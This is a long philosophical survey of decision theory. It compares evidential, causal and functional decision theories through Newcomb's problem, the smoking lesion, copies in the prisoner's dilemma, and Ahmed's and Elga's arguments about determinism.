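Transparency explains why an agent doesn't normally settle a decision by looking at evidence about her own habits. It gives less support to Ramsey's claim about the past. A Newcomb player who wonders what she will find if she takes one box is asking about the box, not about herself. She can answer by considering the predictor's record, without predicting her own choice. The toast example doesn't show that she should ignore that record.

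If choices do have evidential autonomy, the rest follows quickly. Let g be the state of all the direct causes of the act. These are already settled when she chooses, so P(g | a) = P(g). Substituting this into the formula for ordinary conditioning gives

P(y | a) = Σ P(y | a, g) P(g | a) = Σ P(y | a, g) P(g) = P(y | do(a)).

The conditional expectations therefore equal the interventional ones. In the smoking-lesion problem, the conditional expectations become −4 for smoking and −14 for abstaining, so an evidentialist would smoke. She would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This derivation applies to ordinary cases, in which the agent hasn't already learned about an effect of her act. Stern's conditions on the chances of choices were meant to secure the same agreement more generally.

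### Causes as what a deliberator needs to know

The derivation shows what would follow from evidential autonomy, but the description of Newcomb's problem seems to rule that autonomy out. One response is to reconsider what it means for an act to cause something. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, proposes that causal beliefs are by definition the beliefs that specify what a deliberating agent's conditional credences should be.

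Price models this on Lewis's account of chance. Lewis thought that part of what makes something a chance is that knowing it should guide a person's credence. If you know that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, you should normally be 50% confident that it will. Lewis allowed an exception for someone with a reliable crystal ball that shows heads. Ned Hall suggested removing the exception by saying that if such a crystal ball existed, the chance of heads wouldn't be 50%.

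Price would treat Newcomb's problem the same way. If the predictor is so uncanny that a deliberating player can't avoid treating one-boxing as evidence of the million, then on his view one-boxing causes the million to be there, and she should take one box on either theory. In more realistic cases, such as the smoking lesion, Price thinks the act isn't evidence to the person deliberating, so both theories give the usual causal advice. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, argue that the possibility of such unusual causation creates a dilemma for causal decision theorists, who have always assumed that the player's choice can't affect the prediction.

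The dominance argument starts from that assumption, so Price can reject its first step. A causal decision theorist will reply that this only changes the meaning of "cause". The million was put in the box, or left out, before the player arrived, and calling her choice a cause doesn't change that. Price anticipates this objection and answers that other theories of causation leave unexplained why causes should matter to someone making a decision. The challenge is fair, but a causal decision theorist could meet it in other ways.

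Fernandes's *A Deliberative Approach to Causation* develops a related account that puts less emphasis on the agent's own beliefs. On this account, A is a cause of B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in what Fernandes calls proper deliberation, would be good evidence of B. For example, taking an umbrella is a cause of staying dry because someone's decision to take one in order to stay dry is good evidence that she will stay dry. Knowing about causes is useful because it leads us to decisions that are evidence of the outcomes we want.

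On this account, causes don't come after their effects, because a decision reached by proper deliberation is never good evidence of a past outcome that the agent was aiming at. In the smoking-lesion problem, suppose someone abstains in order not to have the lesion. People with the lesion could have the same aim, so her decision is poor evidence that she lacks the lesion, even though abstaining is good evidence of this in the population.

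A reliable predictor is harder for this account to accommodate. If the predictor can foresee decisions that people reach by careful deliberation, taking one box to get the million looks like excellent evidence that the million is there. A defender of the account would have to say either that such a player can't deliberate properly or that her choice causes the earlier prediction.

On accounts like these, the do-operator describes the deliberator's standpoint. Deleting the arrows into an act means that the person choosing it treats the act as evidence only of what may follow from it. Interventional expectation is then the conditional expectation that a deliberator ought to have, so she doesn't have to choose which one to maximise.

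### Circularity and worlds without agents

One worry is that these accounts explain causation by using causal ideas. Fernandes makes this complaint about the interventionist theories of Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, which define causation by what would happen under an intervention and define an intervention in causal terms. Interventionists say we should care about causal relations because they are useful for control, but they then explain control in terms of interventions. Fernandes calls this circle too small to be explanatory.

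Deciding to do one thing for the sake of another also sounds like a causal notion. Fernandes tries to avoid the difficulty by describing deliberation in terms of belief. The agent's beliefs must leave open what she will decide, and she must believe that her decision will settle what she does. Fernandes also doesn't insist on reducing causation to evidence, since the two could be connected even if causation were basic.

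Using such an account to defend evidential autonomy creates a smaller circle. Suppose someone argues that a present choice is no evidence about the past because it can't cause anything in the past. If she then explains that it can't cause anything in the past because it is no evidence about the past, she has given no reason for either claim. To avoid the circle, she needs an independent argument that deliberation removes the evidence, and the reliable predictor is a direct challenge to any such argument.

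Agency accounts also need to allow for causes where there are no agents, such as the ice that cracked rocks long before anyone could decide anything. Fernandes's account concerns what would be good evidence if an agent were deciding, so it doesn't require anyone to be present. But nobody can decide that an earthquake should happen. To apply the account there, we have to imagine an agent who can, and it is hard to say what her decision would be evidence of without relying on what we already know about the effects of earthquakes. Price is more willing to accept that causation has a subjective side, as Lewis did for chance.

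### Causation without a deliberator

Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, offers an account of causation that doesn't mention agents. Papineau wants to explain why scientists can often work out what causes what from correlations alone. Papineau proposes that causes come earlier than their effects in a system of laws whose background influences are independent of one another. "Earlier" refers to the order of the equations, not to time.

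Suppose weight and anxiety both raise blood pressure. Let u, v and w be background influences that are independent of one another. In suitable units, the laws might be:

weight = u

anxiety = v

blood pressure = weight + anxiety + w.

Algebra alone doesn't tell us which way the causation runs, since we can rearrange the equations to put blood pressure first:

blood pressure = u + v + w

weight = blood pressure − (v + w).

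But the background influence on blood pressure is now u + v + w, and the one on weight is −(v + w). Both depend on v and w, so they are correlated. Only the original order keeps the background influences independent, which is why weight is a cause of blood pressure instead of an effect.

This independence holds whether or not anyone is deliberating. Papineau therefore thinks causation comes before rational action in the order of explanation. We first identify what an act would cause, and then say a rational agent chooses acts for their influence on the results she wants.

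Papineau also denies that actions are generally interventions. Parents' wealth affects both which school they choose and how well their children do in exams. Suppose that half of families are wealthy, and that 80% of wealthy families choose an expensive school, compared with 20% of other families. The children's chances of passing are:

| | Expensive school | Ordinary school |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy family | 0.9 | 0.8 |
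| Other family | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Overall, 84% of children at expensive schools pass, compared with 56% at ordinary schools. This 28-point difference is much larger than the effect of the school, which is 10 points for both kinds of family. If parents' choices were interventions, the difference would also be 10 points. Papineau points out that researchers have to worry about misleading correlations because people's actions have causes that also affect the results.

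Papineau would have a parent compare the schools at each level of wealth and average the differences, weighted by how likely each level is, which is the adjustment formula again. A parent can therefore use interventional probabilities without believing that she is intervening, contrary to Glymour and Meek's proposal. She also doesn't need evidential autonomy, because the calculation removes the influence of wealth even if her choice is evidence of her wealth.

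In the simplest case, where the expensive school never lowers a child's chances, the averaged difference is the probability that choosing that school decides whether the child passes. This partly meets Fernandes's demand that a theory of causation explain why causes matter to us, because a parent who wants her child to pass has reason to care whether her choice will be decisive.

But it doesn't settle which expectation she should maximise. Papineau says that correlations are a poor guide to action because rational choices must have a causal impact on the chance of the desired result. Evidentialists deny that requirement. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has no chance of determining whether the million is there. An evidentialist can accept that and the rest of Papineau's account of causation, and still take one box.

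## Intervening on the act or on the reasoning that produces it

Most of the interventions so far have been on the agent's act, but she could instead suppose a change to one of the act's causes. A player in Newcomb's problem can ask what would happen if her hand reached for one box, if she were the kind of person who takes one box, or if her current reasoning led her to choose one box. These suppositions can lead to different choices, so she has to decide what the "do" in E[U | do(a)] applies to.

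### Adding the agent's policy to the graph

A policy is a rule that gives an act for every situation the agent might face. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add policies to causal graphs. In a mechanised causal graph, each ordinary variable has a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of a choice is the agent's policy, and the mechanism of a prediction is the predictor's way of forecasting. In Newcomb's problem, two chains of arrows run from the policy to the winnings:

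policy → choice → winnings

policy → way of forecasting → prediction → winnings.

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and q as the player's credence that the million is there, the calculations are:

| | What happens to the prediction | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the choice | The choice is evidence about the policy, and so about the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 |
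| Intervene on the choice | Nothing, because the arrow from policy to choice is gone | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Intervene on the policy | It changes with the policy | $990,000 | $11,000 |

A causal decision theorist can agree that the right policy would be worth a lot of money. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a player can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Causal decision theory recommends signing if she can do so before the prediction, because she will then take one box and the predictor will probably foresee it. But after the prediction, she can no longer change the policy that the predictor examined. The last row therefore shows what kind of player it would have been best to be, as did Sjölander's measure of imposing a theory on a whole population, but it takes a further argument to show that she should now act like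 that kind of player.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, offer such an argument. They think an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which takes her beliefs and goals and returns an act. Let F stand for the output of this function in her present situation. Functional decision theory tells her to choose the act a that maximises

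E[U | do(F = a)].

F represents the result of a calculation, wherever anyone carries it out. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither influences the other, but both show 7336 because the sum has only one answer. If we imagine the sum having a different answer, we should imagine both displays showing that answer. They say the displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function.

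Suppose Newcomb's predictor runs the player's own decision procedure and makes a mistake 1% of the time. Changing the procedure's output changes both the choice and the likely prediction, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

The player takes one box without believing that her choice affects the past. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the dominance argument because it changes the act while holding the prediction fixed, although both depend on the same calculation. They add that each way of imagining alternatives has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't show which way is correct.

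### How this differs from conditional expectation

In Newcomb's problem, functional decision theory gives the same figures as conditioning, but the two rules disagree about the smoking lesion. Newcomb's predictor has to model the agent's reasoning, while the lesion causes cancer without modelling it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) explains that only smoking depends on the agent's decision procedure in the lesion problem, so intervening on the procedure gives the same result as intervening on the act. With the earlier figures, smoking is worth −4 and abstaining −14, so she smokes.

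The lesion may work by making people enjoy smoking, in which case people with and without it reason from different goals. Yudkowsky and Soares model this with an agent who doesn't know whether she enjoys smoking, which is worth $1,000 to people with the lesion and -$1 to everyone else. If she is running the version of the procedure that enjoys smoking, changing that version's output makes a difference only if she has the lesion, so smoking comes out ahead by $1,000 times her credence in the lesion. They consider such ignorance of one's own desires so contrived that they recommend abandoning the example.

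They prefer a blackmail case that self-knowledge doesn't resolve. A woman's house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest blackmailer knows whether it does and can predict her perfectly. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that there are no termites, so under evidential decision theory she should pay.

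Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. If her procedure outputs "pay", the letter comes whenever there are no termites, and her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. If it outputs "refuse", her expected loss is $10,000. Under functional decision theory, she should therefore refuse. She should also refuse under causal decision theory, because paying can't get rid of termites.

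### Playing against an exact copy

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of herself. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent who intervenes on her act calculates that defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever her copy does, so she defects. An agent who intervenes on the output of the procedure they share compares $1,000,000 for cooperating with $1,000 for defecting, so she cooperates.

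Intervening on her own policy isn't enough to make a player cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues imagine two programs with identical source code, which a computer turns into a policy for each player. On the ordinary, physical understanding of causation, changing one player's policy doesn't change the other's, because the shared code is only a common cause. Functional decision theory instead supposes that the code produces a different policy everywhere it is run. MacDermott and colleagues call this logical causation.

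The problems together separate four rules:

| | Newcomb's problem | Exact copy | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act | One box | Cooperate | Abstain |
| Intervene on the act | Both boxes | Defect | Smoke |
| Intervene on one's own policy | One box | Defect | Smoke |
| Intervene on the procedure's output | One box | Cooperate | Smoke |

Cooperation doesn't require logical causation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that have beliefs about their own policies as well as their environment. Such an agent can learn that similar agents behave similarly, which gives it a reason to cooperate with a copy of itself.

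The right choice is less clear when the other player is only similar. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, considers a player who regards herself and her partner as typical members of some group. If she cooperates, she should expect more of the group to cooperate. With the payoffs above, evidential decision theory therefore recommends cooperating unless she already has evidence equivalent to about 1,000 earlier choices, evenly split. But if members of the group are paired at random, cooperators average $1,000 less than defectors, and Neal thinks she should defect. Functional decision theory gives no clear advice until someone specifies how similar two people's reasoning must be to count as the same procedure.

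### Conditioning on the next act or on a whole policy

Evidentialists also have to decide what to condition on when they face a series of choices. Everitt and colleagues distinguish an agent who conditions only on her next act from one who conditions on her whole future policy.

Their example uses the parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for it and remove it, and she may later meet a kitten, though kittens are rare. Suppose her credence that she has the parasite is 0.2, but would fall to 0.059 if she took into account that she wouldn't pet a kitten. Suppose also that the parasite would cost her 100 and the doctor 10. If she conditions only on her next act, staying at home has an expected cost of about 20, so she sees the doctor. If she conditions on her policy, she takes into account that she wouldn't pet a kitten, even though she will probably never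 meet one, and the expected cost of staying at home falls to 5.9, so she doesn't see the doctor.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the causal rule doesn't divide in this way, because intervening on a future act provides no evidence about the present. They treat a policy as a list of future acts to set one by one, so their proof doesn't apply to intervening on a policy that a predictor has already examined, as in the mechanised graph.

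The choice also depends on what the agent has already seen. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, she can see into both boxes, and the predictor has put the million in one of them if it expects her to take only that box on seeing the money. Once she sees the million, conditioning on her act and intervening on it both favour taking the extra $1,000. Conditioning on her policy as well as on what she sees gives the same result. She leaves the $1,000 only if she evaluates policies as though she hadn't yet looked, which MacDermott and colleagues call being "updateless". A policy of taking one box on seeing the million is then worth $990,010, compared with $11,000 for always taking both.

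Functional decision theory is updateless, but MacDermott and colleagues also describe updateless versions of evidential and causal decision theory. They think the evidential version is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, because it needs no account of logical causation and the two seem to disagree only in questionable problems such as the smoking lesion.

### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

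If a decision procedure is a fixed function, its output in a given situation is a mathematical fact, and a different output is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 not being 7336. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that we have no good model of supposing such impossibilities. In mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction, so if the procedure had a different output, the opaque box would be both full and empty. The agent's probabilities would also become incoherent if she remained certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out.

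Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical difficulty, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that nobody has proved or refuted, even though either the conjecture or its negation must be impossible. This is a fair reply for an agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will decide, but being uncertain about F isn't enough for her to know what else would change with it. She also needs a graph of logical dependence, which the theory takes as given. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to discover such a graph by observation or experiment.

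Schwarz suggests supposing instead that one is the kind of agent who chooses a, which is possible. But this supposition seems closer to intervening on one's own policy, so it wouldn't by itself justify cooperating with a copy.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that causal decision theorists also imagine impossible things, such as an act changing while the procedure that produces it stays the same. Schwarz denies this, arguing that a causal decision theorist who imagines taking one box can also imagine that her procedure recommends it, while leaving the contents of the boxes as they are.

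### Whether two systems run the same procedure

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same in both countries, but the same function if the foreign convention is the reverse of ours. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which function a physical device computes, and therefore none about whether a predictor runs the player's procedure.

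To treat two devices with different notation as running the same computation, functional decision theory needs a stricter test than whether one device's results can be translated into the other's. A lesion that was perfectly correlated with smoking would pass that test too. Abram Demski, who defends related theories, replies to MacAskill that other decision theories face similar problems when agents are computer programs that can prove things about their own acts.

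MacAskill also points out that a predictor needn't model anyone's reasoning. If Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where players come from. Functional decision theory would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Demski suggests accepting that result, but MacAskill thinks it removes much of the theory's appeal, because the case for one-boxing didn't seem to depend on how the predictor worked.

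Neal argues that causal decision theory already distinguishes these cases. If the predictor relies on statistical patterns, the player should take both boxes. If it simulates her thoughts in full, she can't tell whether she is the real player or the simulation, whose choice determines whether the million is there. Suppose she is 50% confident that she is the simulation and cares about the real player's winnings. Taking one box then adds $500,000 in expectation, while taking the extra $1,000 adds only $500. This reasoning doesn't extend to a prisoner facing an exact copy of herself, because even if she can't tell which of the two she is, her act doesn't affect the other's.

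### Advice that is worse once the facts are known

MacAskill's best-known objection to functional decision theory involves two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. Taking the left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if she chooses it. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because it expected her to choose the right-hand box. Under functional decision theory, she should still take the left-hand box, because if her decision procedure recommended that box, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and not put a bomb in it.

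Demski defends taking the left-hand box by arguing that we should judge a policy by its expected utility before the agent sees anything. A policy of taking the right-hand box costs $100, while a policy of taking the left-hand box almost always costs nothing. By that standard, the left-hand policy is better unless the agent values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill answers that an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one. It may still be best to be a person who would choose otherwise, but MacAskill thinks this is a fact about character and doesn't make the act rational.

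Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar but more sympathetic example. A driver will rescue a man from the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once he is safe. If he follows causal or evidential decision theory, he would not pay after reaching the city, so she leaves him to die. A follower of functional decision theory would pay, so she would rescue him.

Agents who follow functional decision theory don't always fare better than causal decision theorists, though. Schwarz imagines someone who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably never have been born. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so the theory tells him to have children. A causal decision theorist in his position would stay childless and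 have a better life.

The bomb case counts against ignoring what one has seen, but a theory can intervene on a decision procedure without doing that. MacDermott and colleagues describe a version of functional decision theory that takes observations into account. It cooperates with an exact copy but takes both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and by the same reasoning it would pay the $100 to avoid the bomb.

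## Choosing when the past and the laws fix the choice

To calculate an interventional expectation, an agent supposes that her act changes while everything she can't affect stays the same. Determinism makes this hard. The laws of nature are deterministic if any two possible worlds that obey them and match at one time match at every time. Suppose our laws are deterministic and a woman keeps her hand down. There is no possible world with the same past and laws in which she raises it. So if she had raised it, either the past or the laws would have been different.

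In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco uses an example from the philosopher Cian Dorr. Suppose the past and the laws of nature determined that you would not blink a moment ago. It is hard to believe that if you had blinked, the distant past would have been different, and just as hard to believe that the laws would have been. You can't affect either of them, so a rule that holds fixed whatever you can't affect should hold both fixed. But there is no possible world in which you blinked and both were the same.

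This is harmless in most decisions, because nothing the agent cares about depends on the exact state of the distant past or on whether the laws have exceptions. Arif Ahmed devised two bets whose prizes do depend on these things.

### The small miracle

In 1979, Lewis gave the most influential account of what would have been different if someone had acted otherwise. A conditional of the form "if she had done a, then y would have happened" is true if y happens in the closest possible worlds where she does a, meaning those most similar to the actual world. On Lewis's account, these worlds match actual history until shortly before the act. Then a "small miracle" breaks the actual laws just enough to produce the act, and afterwards these worlds follow the actual laws again.

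*Causal Decision Theory is false* gives the example of Richard Nixon not pressing the button on his washing machine. In the closest world where he presses it, perhaps one extra neuron fires in his brain. His hand then moves, the machine starts, and his clothes are ready an hour later.

Deleting the arrows into an act in a causal graph also leaves the distant past unchanged, but it differs from Lewis's method in how it treats the moments just before the act. Lewis's miracle changes a neuron in Nixon's brain, whereas an intervention on the button leaves that neuron as it was, even if the graph has an arrow from the neuron to the button.

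Lewis's miracle and the deletion of arrows also differ in what they imply about the laws. The miracle happens in a complete possible world where the actual laws have an exception, so they are not strictly true there. Deleting arrows is a step in a calculation that suspends one mechanism without describing a world in which something suspends it, and it leaves open what has happened to the laws. Fusco lists Pearl's do-operator among several ways of analysing this kind of supposition, and thinks it is an open question whether they are all equivalent.

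### A bet on the past

In Ahmed's bet on the past, Suzie is certain that determinism is true, but still regards herself as having a decision to make. She must choose between two bets on a proposition P. P says that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she will take Bet 2. The bets pay as follows:

| | P is true | P is false |
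|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

P mentions the laws, but only the laws of the actual world, so whether it is true depends entirely on what the world was like on that day. If Suzie took the other bet, a small miracle would occur now and the distant past would be the same. Her choice therefore makes no difference to P. If c is her credence in P, the causal values of the bets are

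Bet 1: 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1

Bet 2: c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10.

Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever the value of c. Deleting the arrows into her choice gives the same figures, because P is not an effect of the choice.

But Suzie is certain that P is true if and only if she takes Bet 2. She is therefore certain that she will lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and win $1 if she takes Bet 2, so the conditional expectations are -$1 for Bet 1 and $1 for Bet 2. If she thinks she is equally likely to take either bet, Bet 1 has a causal value of $4.50, even though she knows that nobody in her position ever wins by taking it. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* compares taking Bet 1 to betting that you are not taking that very bet.

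Further deliberation doesn't help her. If she becomes certain she will take Bet 1, c falls to 0 and Bet 1 is worth −$1, but Bet 2 appears to be worth −$10. If she becomes certain she will take Bet 2, Bet 1 appears to be worth $10. Bet 1 is therefore the only ratifiable option.

*Causal Decision Theory is false* argues that Bet 1 amounts to a bet against the laws of nature. If the actual laws hold for the next five minutes, Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 wins $1. Bet 1 wins $10 only if something breaks those laws, and Suzie is certain that nothing will.

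A causal decision theorist might answer that this is just Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where she already takes both boxes. The paper replies that opinion is divided about Newcomb's problem, but that everyone who heard about Suzie's bets, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, including the causal decision theorists, who insisted that their theory didn't recommend Bet 1. It adds that only someone with outlandish beliefs expects to meet a perfect predictor, whereas plenty of sensible people believe in determinism. An informal poll can't show which bet is rational, but it suggests that two-boxers need to explain why they treat the two cases differently.

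Someone who thinks freedom and determinism are incompatible could say that Suzie has no free choice for decision theory to assess. The paper therefore offers a version with laws that involve chance. Suppose the laws make it 80% likely that Suzie takes Bet 2 if a past state Q obtained and Bet 1 if it didn't. Her credence in Q is 0.2 if she takes Bet 1 and 0.8 if she takes Bet 2. Bet 1 now pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. Bet 1 is better by $2 either way, but its conditional expectation is −$0.20, compared with $0.20 for Bet 2. This version seems less damaging because it is an ordinary Newcomb problem in which the past takes the place of a predictor who is right 80% of the time, and two-boxers already accept a lower conditional expectation in such problems.

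Another possible reply uses Price's account of causation. On that account, Suzie's choice causes P to be true or false because it is evidence about P even for her, so causal decision theory recommends Bet 2. The paper allows this reply but points out a drawback, which is that every human action would influence the distant past if determinism is true.

### A bet on the laws

In Ahmed's other case, the agent bets on the laws themselves. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, describe a scientist who has strong evidence for a deterministic theory D, which says that certain regularities are laws without exceptions. She must either endorse or deny D in a paper she is finishing. She cares only about being right, and values being right at 1 and being wrong at 0. Since she is confident that D is true, it seems obvious that she should endorse it.

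The small-miracle account gives a different answer. Suppose she is 95% confident in D, and 60% confident that she will endorse it whether or not it is true. Suppose also that if D is false, it would be false whatever she did. The possibilities are:

| | Probability | Would she be right to endorse D? | Would she be right to deny D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true and she will endorse it | 0.57 | Yes | Yes |
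| D is true and she will deny it | 0.38 | No | No |
| D is false | 0.05 | No | Yes |

In the top row, she will endorse D and be right. If she denied it instead, a small miracle would have to occur, which would make D false and her denial right too. In the middle row, she will deny D and be wrong. If she endorsed it instead, a small miracle would again make D false, so her endorsement would also be wrong.

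Endorsing D therefore has a value of 0.57 and denying it 0.62. Denying it is at least as good in every row, so she has no reason to endorse D, however strong her evidence. The conditional expectations are 0.95 for endorsing and 0.05 for denying.

### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that the difficulty extends well beyond Lewis's account of conditionals. The proof covers every theory that scores an act by supposing that the agent performs it and averaging utility with the resulting probabilities. These theories include evidential decision theory and the causal theories of Lewis, Skyrms, Joyce, and Gibbard and Harper.

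The proof uses two decisions with the same options and the same initial credences. The agent can raise her hand or keep it down, and she is more than 50% confident in D. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900 was one that, together with D, entails that she raises her hand now. She is certain that she can't affect H or D.

In the bet on the laws, raising her hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. Being right is worth 1 and being wrong is worth 0.

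In the other decision, which Elga calls "Newcomb on the past", she receives a large prize M if H is true and a small prize T if she keeps her hand down. H being true corresponds to the million being in the opaque box, and keeping her hand down corresponds to taking both boxes. Keeping her hand down is better by T whether H is true or false.

Suppose a theory endorses D in the bet on the laws and takes two boxes in every version of the other decision. Let its probabilities after each supposition be:

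| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The two zeros follow from the definition of H. If D is true and she raises her hand, the world in 1900 must have been in a state that led to her raising it, so H is true. If H and D are both true, she can't keep her hand down. Each row adds up to 1. The proof has three steps.

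1. In the bet on the laws, raising her hand has a value of a, the probability that D is true. Keeping it down has a value of d + f, the probability that D is false. Since the theory endorses D, a > d + f.
2. In Newcomb on the past, raising her hand has a value of M(a + b) and keeping it down has a value of Md + T. Since the theory takes two boxes, a + b − d < T/M. This must hold however small T is compared with M, so a + b − d can't be above zero, and a ≤ d − b.
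3. Together these give d + f < d − b, so b + f < 0. But b and f are probabilities, so they can't add up to less than zero.

Therefore, no theory of this kind can both endorse D and recommend taking two boxes in every such case. But if the only prizes were the usual $1,000,000 and $1,000, the inequalities would require b + f to be below 0.001, which is very demanding but not contradictory.

Evidential decision theorists have an easy answer, since they endorse D and accept taking one box. Causal decision theorists have to give something up, and a few might stop endorsing D. Elga notes that if the laws of nature are just the best summary of everything that happens, as some accounts hold, a choice might have some influence on what they are. Most replies instead reject the two-boxing premise or the assumption that a theory must suppose in the same way throughout.

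### Letting the past be different

Dorr holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary. On his view, if you had blinked, the microscopic state of the world would always have been slightly different, but large-scale history would have been much the same.

In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara recounts one of Dorr's examples in favour of this view. Frank has spent his career correctly defending a deterministic law that Nancy wrongly believes has exceptions. The small-miracle account implies that if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern during their debate, his whole career would have been devoted to a mistake, which seems clearly false.

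Dorr's view gives the expected answers to both of Ahmed's bets. If Suzie took Bet 1, the distant past would be one that leads to Bet 1, so P would be false and she would lose $1. If the scientist denied D, D would still be true and she would be wrong. In Newcomb on the past, the view implies that the agent should raise her hand, because H would be true if she did. Dorr therefore rejects Elga's two-boxing premise. A defender can say that people rarely care about the exact microscopic state of the world in 1900, so the theory still supports taking two boxes in ordinary versions of Newcomb's problem.

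Dorr's view, however, runs into the same problem with bets about the past. Williamson and Sandgren imagine a scientist who is convinced of determinism and has excellent evidence that the universe was once in a certain state. She must endorse or deny the claim that it was in that state. Suppose she is going to endorse it, correctly. On Dorr's view, the past would have been different if she had denied it, so her denial could have been right too. The table for the bet on the laws applies again, with the claim about the past state in place of D, and she has no reason to endorse what she believes.

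Kment finds another problem by moving the word "actual" in Suzie's bet. The new proposition is that the laws, together with the *actual* state of the world yesterday at noon, determine that she takes Bet 2. On Dorr's view, the laws would be the same whatever she did, and the proposition refers to yesterday's state as it actually was, so her choice makes no difference to whether it is true. With the same payoffs, Bet 1 is again ahead by $9, even though she is still certain to lose $1 if she takes it.

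These bets are more contrived than a scientist's endorsement of a theory. But Newcomb's problem is too, so causal decision theorists can hardly dismiss the bets as far-fetched.

### Holding both the past and the laws fixed

Elga's proof needs the two zeros in the table, but a calculation on a causal graph doesn't have to include them. If the graph includes H and D, and neither is an effect of the act, deleting the arrows into the act leaves the agent's credences in both unchanged. In the bet on the laws, endorsing D then has an interventional expectation of P(D), which is above one half, and denying D has an expectation of 1 − P(D). In Newcomb on the past, keeping her hand down is worth T more than raising it. Interventional expectation therefore gives both verdicts that Elga's proof seemed to rule out.

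It does so by giving positive probability to something impossible, such as H and D both being true while she keeps her hand down. Elga also proves that any rule that holds both fixed must do this if she is more than 50% confident in D. If the probability of D is the same in both rows of the table, then a = e. If the probability of H is the same, then a + b = d. Since d + e + f = 1, 2a + b + f = 1, so a, which is the probability of D, can't be above one half.

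Causal graphs also do not usually include laws of nature as variables, because the arrows and equations normally represent the laws. An intervention suspends the mechanism that produces the act, but if D is true, this mechanism never fails. Anyone who uses the calculation needs to explain what it means for D to remain true when the mechanism is suspended.

One explanation uses impossible worlds, which are ways things could not have been. Williamson and Sandgren adapt this idea from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. In the closest world where the scientist denies D, the past and the laws are as they actually are, and only her act is impossible. She would then be right to endorse D if and only if it is true, so her credence in D settles what she should do. Williamson and Sandgren have to add that a world with fewer impossibilities is closer, other things being equal. Otherwise the closest world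 where she denies D might be one where she also endorses it.

In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (2022), Gallow also tries to hold the past and the laws fixed. McNamara groups this theory with others that evaluate conditionals using causal models. Elga's second result implies that a theory of this kind can't treat every supposition as describing a single possible world.

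Readers who dislike impossible worlds can use Williamson and Sandgren's other proposal, which interprets D as a claim about the actual world. If the scientist had denied D, a miracle would have occurred, but it would still be true that D holds in *this* world. A critic could insist that the bet is about whichever world would exist if she made it. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this isn't a coherent decision, because the ways her acts could lead to outcomes would depend on which act she chose. They add that scientists who debate the laws of nature want to know about the actual world.

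None of this helps Suzie, because any rule that holds the distant past fixed puts Bet 1 $9 ahead, whether or not it also holds the laws fixed. The bet on the past therefore needs a separate answer.

### Whether Suzie has a decision to make

Joyce answers that dominance reasoning doesn't apply to Suzie's bets because she isn't facing a real decision. If P is true, she can't take Bet 1, and if P is false, she can't take Bet 2. Whatever she does, she could not have done better, so decision theory has nothing to recommend. The same reply applies to Newcomb on the past.

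Even if determinism is true, this doesn't turn every choice into a non-decision. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can describe the possible states as rain and no rain, and both are compatible with either act. Suzie can't describe her possible states so that each is compatible with either act, because her winnings depend on the facts that determine her choice.

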